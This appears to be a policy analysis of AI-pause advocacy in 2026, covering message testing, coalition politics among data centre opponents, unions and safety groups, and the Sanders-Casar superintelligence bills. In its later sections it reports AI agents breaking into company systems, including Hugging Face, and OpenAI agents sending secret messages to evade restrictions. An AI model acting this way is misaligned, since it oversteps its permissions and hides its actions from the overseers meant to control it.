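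Jobs came first in the American test but somewhere in the middle in the British one. The American test had no environmental messages, and the British one didn't include children's relationships with chatbots, so we can't tell which nearer harm would work best in either country. Extinction came last in both tests, and that result is more convincing because their methods were quite different.

The most frightening message may also differ from the one that most motivates people to act. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, a report on a London protest, says Social Change Lab found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. But in the lab's trial, the environment was the issue that most increased people's willingness to act.

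*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a study led by Tabi Ward, measured only concern. In it, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about a risk such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. All the stories raised concern, but those about an individual victim raised it more than those that gave statistics. This favours leading with nearer harms, since extinction has no victims yet, although a campaigner could write about a family in an imagined future.

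Messages about extinction seem to change how people feel about it, at least briefly, since Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about catastrophe made readers more concerned about it. A study of Americans and Dutch people, *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, is harder to interpret because it counted any increase in a person's estimate of extinction risk as a success, whether from 5% to 6% or from 5% to 50%.

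The test results are therefore reasonably consistent. Warnings of extinction can make people more worried, but they are less effective than other messages at getting people to act.

### The case for saying extinction outright

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks many people who worry about extinction undermine their message by sounding embarrassed. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that listeners notice a speaker's shame and treat the belief as shameful, but are more likely to take the danger seriously if the speaker treats AI as "an obvious serious threat". He also suspects that people mistake their own discomfort for evidence that the audience would react badly.

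This is plausible, but Soares relies largely on his own experience, and confidence can also make a false claim more persuasive. One reply to him is that speakers shouldn't be ashamed of a belief, but shouldn't treat it as obvious when their audience doesn't. People also differ in what they can honestly say. Soares can say that superintelligence would kill us all, whereas a typical ESPAI respondent could say only that there is a 5% or 10% chance of extinction or something about as bad.

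80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026) similarly advises people who don't work on AI to tell friends, family and colleagues candidly about their concerns, because people decide which opinions are reasonable by listening to those they trust. None of the message tests measured this effect, since their participants read text on a screen.

One PauseAI organiser tried leading with other harms, expecting recruits to come to worry about extinction later, much as people who become vegan for the environment often start to care about animals. The organiser persuaded the administrators of the Facebook group Artists Against Generative AI, which had about 80,000 members, to share PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright also got little attention, and after about a year the organiser decided that PauseAI should lead with extinction.

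That is one person's account, and the artists may have ignored PauseAI because they already knew it as a group about extinction. A separate artists' group might have done better, and a musician angry about copyright did start PauseAI's branch in Boise. Still, the organiser counted recruits, which the message tests didn't measure.

Another reason to mention extinction is that a pause won on other grounds could end too soon. Suppose campaigners win a pause by talking only about water and electricity. AI companies then build data centres that recycle their water and generate their own power. Voters have what they wanted, so the government lifts the pause, although the models are no safer. This is plausible, since the median American who didn't support a local data centre would have changed their mind for a one-time tax rebate of $10,000.

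Campaigners could reply that even a short pause gives them time to explain the larger danger, and that a law can require safety tests whatever persuaded people to support it. But politicians would struggle to defend those tests if hardly anyone had argued for them. A pollster could test how serious the problem is by giving half of a sample an argument about children and the other half an argument about extinction. The pollster would then ask those who supported a pause whether they would end it in return for strict child-safety rules. If many more of those given the argument about children said yes, the choice of opening argument would affect how long a pause lasts as well as how many people support it.

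There is also a moral argument for mentioning extinction, because a campaigner who fears it but talks only about water bills prevents listeners from judging the real reason for wanting a pause. But campaigners can honestly start with a nearer harm if they believe it is real, describe it accurately and don't hide their larger fear.

### Did a public talk change people's minds?

The best evidence that a frank warning about extinction can persuade people comes from the Harvard event in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about why superintelligence could kill everyone. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterward. About 180 people attended. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of the 89 attendees whose anonymous surveys from before and after the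 event could be matched.

They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies could proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) gave the same answer afterwards, while 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

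| How much they had heard about the risk before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The event had the largest effect on people who knew little about the subject, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to persuade the public. But they weren't typical newcomers, since they had chosen to attend an evening talk on human extinction, and their estimates beforehand were about as high as everyone else's. The decline among experts is based on only two people.

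The study had no comparison group, and half the audience is missing from the results. Participants answered straight after hearing the argument, when some may have felt pressure to agree, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. The two men who appeared on stage also wrote the study. An hour of conversation is also hard to reproduce in a leaflet. In Field's experiment, AI researchers who spent less than five minutes reading a warning hardly changed their views.

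The survey included no question about a pause and nothing to sign, so it doesn't contradict the British trial. Someone can leave a lecture thinking extinction is more likely than not and still do nothing about it.

### Do the warnings of September 2026 change the answer?

The attention that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic weakens part of the case for leading with nearer harms. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025, when three years of warnings had produced little public interest. Less than a year later, Coxon's posts about extinction reached more than 100 million people overnight, so the psychological barriers don't prevent such a warning from getting attention.

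But Coxon's posts differed from the messages in the tests in at least two ways. He had helped build the models and had just quit his job, so people had more reason to believe him than an anonymous sentence in a survey. AI agents had also broken into real companies' systems that summer, which made loss of control less abstract. Campaign groups can't easily reproduce either condition, though some are looking for more familiar messengers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes an event in Berkeley where people who usually make videos about romance novels or climate change learned how to talk about rogue AI.

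There is less evidence that the warnings moved the public to act. The November march in San Francisco was smaller than the one in July, and polls taken after Coxon's posts showed no more support for a pause than the one taken just before. Even 80,000 Hours, which sees a "huge cascading shift in attitudes", says that the issue isn't yet extremely important to most people. So far, the events of September suggest that warnings of extinction can get attention, but not that they mobilise people well.

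The warnings may have had more effect on politicians, who can call a hearing without a mass movement. ControlAI had already persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures. A campaigner could reasonably talk to a legislator about extinction and to a parents' group about chatbots, as long as neither would be surprised to hear what the other was told.

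Both main message tests took place before September, so a message about extinction might now do better. Social Change Lab could find out by repeating its trial with the same arguments and adding a version in which the warning comes from someone who has worked on the models.

### Is it manipulative to test messages?

Andrew Ng, who dismissed the September warnings as public relations, objects to this whole line of research. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He criticises organisations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". He cites a large British study, apparently Social Change Lab's, and expects many messages about warfare and the environment because those tested well.

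Ng compares exaggerated fear of AI with the fear of nuclear energy, which he says oil companies spread for years. Countries built fewer nuclear plants, burned more fossil fuel and suffered millions of early deaths from air pollution. He thinks exaggerated fear could similarly deprive people of AI's benefits.

Social Change Lab hasn't hidden its purpose. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab promises to identify messages that make people more willing to join campaigns, advise at least two advocacy organisations and publish the results openly. The proposal starts from polls in which majorities worry about AI and want stronger regulation. On this view, the lab is helping people act on opinions they already hold, much as a health charity might test which leaflet gets smokers to call a helpline.

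This is a good answer to the charge that testing messages is manipulative in itself, but it doesn't show that the winning message is accurate. Ng argues that the public already thinks data centres are far worse for the environment than they are. If he is right, campaigners who lead with the environment because it scored 100 will spread that misconception, however open they are about their choice.

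His criticism applies more strongly to Trippenbach and colleagues, who recommend talking about jobs and children partly as a way to get policies against catastrophe. They say so in a public paper, but a parent who receives a leaflet about chatbots won't have read it. The campaigners could answer most of the objection by saying on the leaflet that they also fear extinction.

Campaigners who lead with extinction could face the same suspicion. Ben's Bites summarises an earlier complaint by the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt that two AI safety groups had tested which phrases best convinced people that AI would cause extinction. "Dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats.

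### Could warnings of extinction encourage violence?

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who, according to Transformer, had written about existential risk from AI and posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. Genetic Literacy Project's *AI doomsday projections* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among the insiders who blamed inflammatory rhetoric from "doomers". PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

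Someone who believes a company is about to kill everyone could conclude that violence is justified, so the worry is reasonable. But one alleged attacker is weak evidence about the effect of a message that millions of people have heard. Nearer harms can also provoke hatred. Many who celebrated the attack online seemed angry at rich executives rather than afraid of extinction, and anger was the emotion most closely tied to action in the British trial. Transformer suggests the attack may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a movement that could turn fear and anger into political action.

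## Can opponents with different fears unite behind one pause?

Opponents who fear different things about AI can support the same pause for a time, but each group has a reason to leave once it gets what it wanted. In 2026, people from the socialist left to the populist right signed the same declaration and spoke from the same stage. But by December, Congress had not passed a pause, and President Trump had refused to slow AI down.

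### Which policy answers which fear?

| Policy | Fears it answers | Fears it leaves untouched | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre moratorium | Higher electricity bills, water use, noise, loss of farmland | Harm to children, loss of control in existing data centres | New rules on power and water, or a fixed date |
| Limits on AI at work | Job losses, surveillance by employers | Electricity bills, harm to children, extinction | The end of a contract or a change in the law |
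| Protections for children | Chatbots that encourage self-harm or dependence | Almost everything else | Nothing planned |
| Halt to training stronger models | Loss of control, new weapons, job losses that only stronger models would cause | Harm from existing models and data centres | Safety rules, reliable tests or a treaty |
| Ban on superintelligence | Extinction or disempowerment by superintelligence | Harm from all weaker systems | Nothing planned, although some versions would end with a scientific consensus and public support |

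A halt to training addresses the widest range of fears, because stronger models could also replace more workers and would probably need more data centres. But it would not help a translator who is already losing work, or a family living next to a finished data centre.

A data centre moratorium reduces the risk of losing control of AI only if it makes computing power scarce. Companies can keep training models in their existing data centres and build new ones elsewhere. Kai Williams gives two examples in Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. A developer that withdrew a project in Matthews, North Carolina, then proposed a similar one a hundred miles to the north. OpenAI has announced a very large data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

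Limits on AI at work are even narrower. After the Hollywood strikes of 2023, studios agreed not to replace writers with generative AI and gave actors control over digital copies of themselves. Neither agreement stops an AI company from training a far more powerful model.

Suppose a state bans new data centres until their owners pay for all the power and power lines the centres need. Before the ban, the average household paid $150 a month for electricity, including $20 for data centre upgrades. After a year the companies agree to pay the $20, so the state lifts the ban and the household's bill falls to $130. One company then builds the data centre it had planned and trains a model ten times larger than its last. Residents who objected to their bills have what they wanted, but the new model is as likely to escape its developers' control as it would have been a year earlier, unless safety researchers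 learned something useful in the meantime. If the company trained the model in another state instead, the ban didn't delay it at all.

This example is close to what has already happened. In March 2026 Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon signed a pledge at the White House to protect households from the cost of powering data centres, according to Fox News. The White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) quotes one supporter as saying that the right approach was "not to stop progress altogether". Texas's governor later paused new connections to the grid until an audit is complete, according to Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026), but an audit of the grid can't show whether a model is safe.

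Paying for power wouldn't satisfy every resident either, since opponents in Gallup's poll complained more often about the use of resources than about costs.

### Why might the coalition fall apart?

Williams doubted in April 2026 that these groups could form an effective coalition, because they disagree about what the threat is and what to do about it. Some fear extinction, and others dismiss that fear as industry hype. Brian Merchant, who writes a newsletter on technology and labour, told Williams that Sanders's remarks about existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". Merchant also doubted that the head of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, could say clearly what unions want from AI policy.

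Some people who fear extinction are just as wary of the left. Phil Hazelden, a programmer, went to a British protest in February organised by PauseAI and the left-leaning group Pull the Plug. He found most of the speeches "frankly dumb" and didn't want to support what he called "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing". The two sides have also backed rival candidates. In a Democratic primary in North Carolina, a political fund led by a prominent AI safety advocate supported Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat a challenger endorsed by Sanders.

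Water is another source of disagreement. Almost two-thirds of the speakers at a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, mentioned how much water a proposed data centre would use. Williams agrees with AI safety advocates that the issue is greatly exaggerated, since data centres use little water compared with factories, farms or leisure. That is true nationally, but a site as large as the one planned near the Snyders' farm could still strain a local supply.

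Residents and safety advocates can therefore both be right about water and still find it hard to campaign together. A safety group will lose its members' trust if it repeats a claim it believes is exaggerated, but it may lose its allies if it corrects them in public. Electricity is an easier subject for a joint campaign. Williams accepts that data centres use a lot of it and that other customers sometimes pay for the upgrades.

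Williams also suspects that many local campaigners will lose interest in AI after they win. Howell Township imposed a six-month moratorium, and the developer withdrew. Factories that make servers and electrical parts for data centres face almost no opposition, which suggests that many campaigners object to a particular building more than to the industry. But those factories provide more permanent jobs than data centres do, so people who dislike AI might tolerate them.

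One of Williams's own examples, the San Francisco march in March, is more encouraging for the coalition. It was about eight times the size of earlier AI safety protests in America. Its organisers left out the details of how a pause by all the companies would work, and Williams thinks this vagueness helped bring more people together. But a law has to specify who must stop and when they may start again.

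Williams wrote before the summer's break-ins and Coxon's resignation, so he may have underestimated how many people would come to worry about loss of control. His point that people leave once they have won doesn't depend on those events, and the electricity pledge shows how companies can make leaving easy.

### What have the groups agreed on?

The broadest agreement so far is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). A coalition of conservatives, progressives, unions and faith groups announced it on 4 March, according to AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). The declaration lists 313 organisations and 908 individual signatories, including Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI.

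The signatories endorse 33 principles, many of which address different fears. The principles would make companies liable for harm, bar them from exploiting children's attachment to chatbots, and require that operators be able to shut powerful systems down. The declaration also repeats the Future of Life Institute's 2025 demand for a conditional prohibition on superintelligence. In a poll of 1,004 likely voters published with the declaration, 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone proves it safe, almost as many as the 73% who wanted children protected from manipulative AI. Including the superintelligence demand therefore doesn't seem to reduce support for the other principles.

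The declaration contains no principle about data centres, electricity or water, although far more people have come to meetings about these than about superintelligence. It also doesn't demand a halt to training all stronger models. The AFL-CIO's Tech Institute supports only "the spirit" of the principles and published a separate statement with eight demands, including stronger bargaining rights and copyright protection, but none about superintelligence. The declaration is therefore good evidence that people with different fears can tolerate each other's demands, but weak evidence that they would all campaign for the same law.

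On 15 September the Future of Life Institute brought many of the same groups together in Washington for the Pro-Human Assembly. Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other to nearly 300 people, as WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports. Parents whose children had killed themselves after talking to chatbots also attended, as did religious leaders and actors. Sanders warned that AI could escape human control. Bannon said "We're not doomers" but opposed giving AI companies "carte blanche".

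Sanders and Bannon disagreed mainly about China. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reports that Sanders wanted Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI, whereas Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology and remove Chinese nationals from American laboratories. This difference matters to anyone who fears extinction, because a pause may not reduce the danger unless a treaty binds China too. Denying China chips might slow it down, but would probably make a treaty harder to reach.

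Voters in different parties agree more than their politicians do. Majorities in both parties supported the September bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and about 60% of voters in every party wanted limits on data centres, according to Common Dreams. If 68% of all voters support the bill and 60% support the limits, between 28% and 60% support both.

Some candidates have appealed to both groups. William Lawrence won a Democratic nomination for Congress in Michigan partly by responding to fears about data centres. After Coxon resigned, Lawrence called for "a pause on the development of AI models and data center construction", according to Common Dreams. Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly, as Stan (2026) reports in *Hit the brakes*. But Ro Khanna, a Democrat who wants an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards, has not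 called for a data centre moratorium, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

### Why do unions disagree about data centres?

Jacobin describes blue-collar and white-collar workers as increasingly on opposite sides. Electricians and other building workers earn their living from data centres while construction lasts, but a programmer who expects AI to take her job has good reason to oppose those data centres.

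Jacobin suggests that because so many people oppose data centres, the unions that build them could bargain for safety measures, job protection and a share of the profits. Such a deal might bring the two sides of the labour movement closer together, but it would make construction unions partners in the expansion of AI and do little for people who want to stop it.

Construction workers might accept a halt to training more easily than a moratorium on building data centres, because a halt would still allow construction. They could lose work anyway, since companies that can't train stronger models would probably order fewer data centres. That depends largely on how quickly use of existing models grows, because running them also takes computing power.

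### How did the bills change during 2026?

In March Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on building or upgrading AI data centres. It could end only after Congress had passed laws that satisfied almost everyone in the coalition. Under the draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders's Senate office, 2026), these laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent job losses and share the companies' wealth with the public. They would also have to ensure that new data centres created union jobs and did not raise electricity bills, harm the environment, receive subsidies or go ahead without local consent.

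The long list of conditions avoids the problem in the electricity example. If companies agreed to pay for their own power, residents would win that concession, but the moratorium would continue until the other conditions were met. The bill also bans exports of AI chips to countries without similar laws, which would make it harder to move data centres abroad. But each condition gives someone a reason to oppose the bill, and no government may ever be able to guarantee that AI won't displace workers. An electrician would have to give up work now in return for better terms at an unknown date.

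Even this list leaves a gap for people who fear loss of control. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise. The proposed government review of products before their release would not have stopped them.

Extinction was already one of Sanders's reasons for the March bill, alongside jobs, surveillance and electricity. One list in the bill cites ten business leaders and scientists. Six of the ten entries are about machines replacing workers, and only Hinton's gives a probability that AI will "wipe us out", although another list includes several calls to slow or pause AI for safety.

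By September it had become the main one. On September 3, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a second bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The announcement from Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes how more than 1,000 OpenAI agents sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. When the sponsors introduced the bill on September 23, Sanders called AI "an existential threat to humanity", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Neither announcement mentions jobs, water or electricity bills. Sanders still talks about jobs in his speeches, so the purpose of the bills changed more than his own concerns did.

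*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the September bill from Sanders and Casar, combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. It defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The 23 September announcement narrows the first part of that definition to AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains.

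According to Teknofilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno* (2026), the pause covers models that take at least 10²⁵ calculations to train, a threshold that would change yearly. Nobody could train or adjust such models during the pause, except to disable them or remove dangerous abilities. The pause has no fixed end date, but companies could resume once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set its safety rules, even if AI was still taking jobs or raising electricity bills.

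Besides superintelligence, the ban covers any system with one of six "precursor" traits, such as resisting shutdown or being able to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies already develop, because its sponsors say existing models can automate research. If that reading is right, ending the pause would allow fewer models than it seems, because companies would first have to remove those traits.

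This clearer focus on loss of control has attracted some supporters and put off others. People who agree about the kind of danger can still disagree about the remedy. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who considers an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" on the current path. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Gary Marcus can see arguments for a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he objects to a permanent ban by the United States alone.

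Neither bill is law. The September bill is still in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Sanders plans to revive it when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. That article, from December, still described the data centre moratorium as a proposal. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so both would have to be reintroduced. Even if a more supportive Congress passed one, Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

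Casar now also wants what he calls a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, and hopes some Republicans will support it. A narrow bill gives opponents fewer provisions to object to, but it also offers residents and workers almost nothing, so its sponsors would have to rely on people who already worry about loss of control.

### What has the pressure achieved, and who deserves the credit?

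Opponents have won the most on data centres, and warnings of extinction can't explain much of that success. The electricity pledge came six months before Coxon resigned, and New York's moratorium two months before. In September the House leadership scheduled a vote on a bill to shield households from the cost of powering data centres, which WKAR describes as a nod to voters' anxiety about AI. The same week, House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium on AI because "China will overlap us".

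The break-ins seem to have moved some politicians on loss of control before the best-known warnings did. Sanders and Casar announced their bill five days before Coxon resigned and based their case on the escaped agents. Ten House members from both parties also cited such escapes when they asked their leaders to speed up AI bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Insiders still mattered, because the sponsors quoted company leaders on losing control of their technology.

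The companies' calls for a slower pace came sooner after Coxon's posts. Dario Amodei proposed a global slowdown within a week. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported his essay but wanted the details worked out. The timing suggests that the warnings helped, but Amodei had often called for regulation before, and Altman also had to answer for the Hugging Face break-in.

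Amodei went further on 30 November, when he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He also proposed laws that would let the government block unsafe models and make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes him as still calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Fear of losing control, inside and outside Anthropic, is a more likely cause of the delay than anger about water or electricity, which would hardly lead a company to spend six weeks on alignment.

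It is a small concession from one company, and critics doubt more will follow. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said nothing in the proposals would stop AI progress from speeding up dramatically. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI pointed out that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft that would override some state laws and limit the government's power to block dangerous models.

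The White House has responded very differently to pressure over existential risk than to pressure over energy costs. In March Trump brought technology executives to the White House to promise lower electricity bills. In June he created a voluntary process for companies to share new models with the government before release, but that was before the break-ins and the September warnings. After the companies asked for a slowdown, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX". A week later he told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports.
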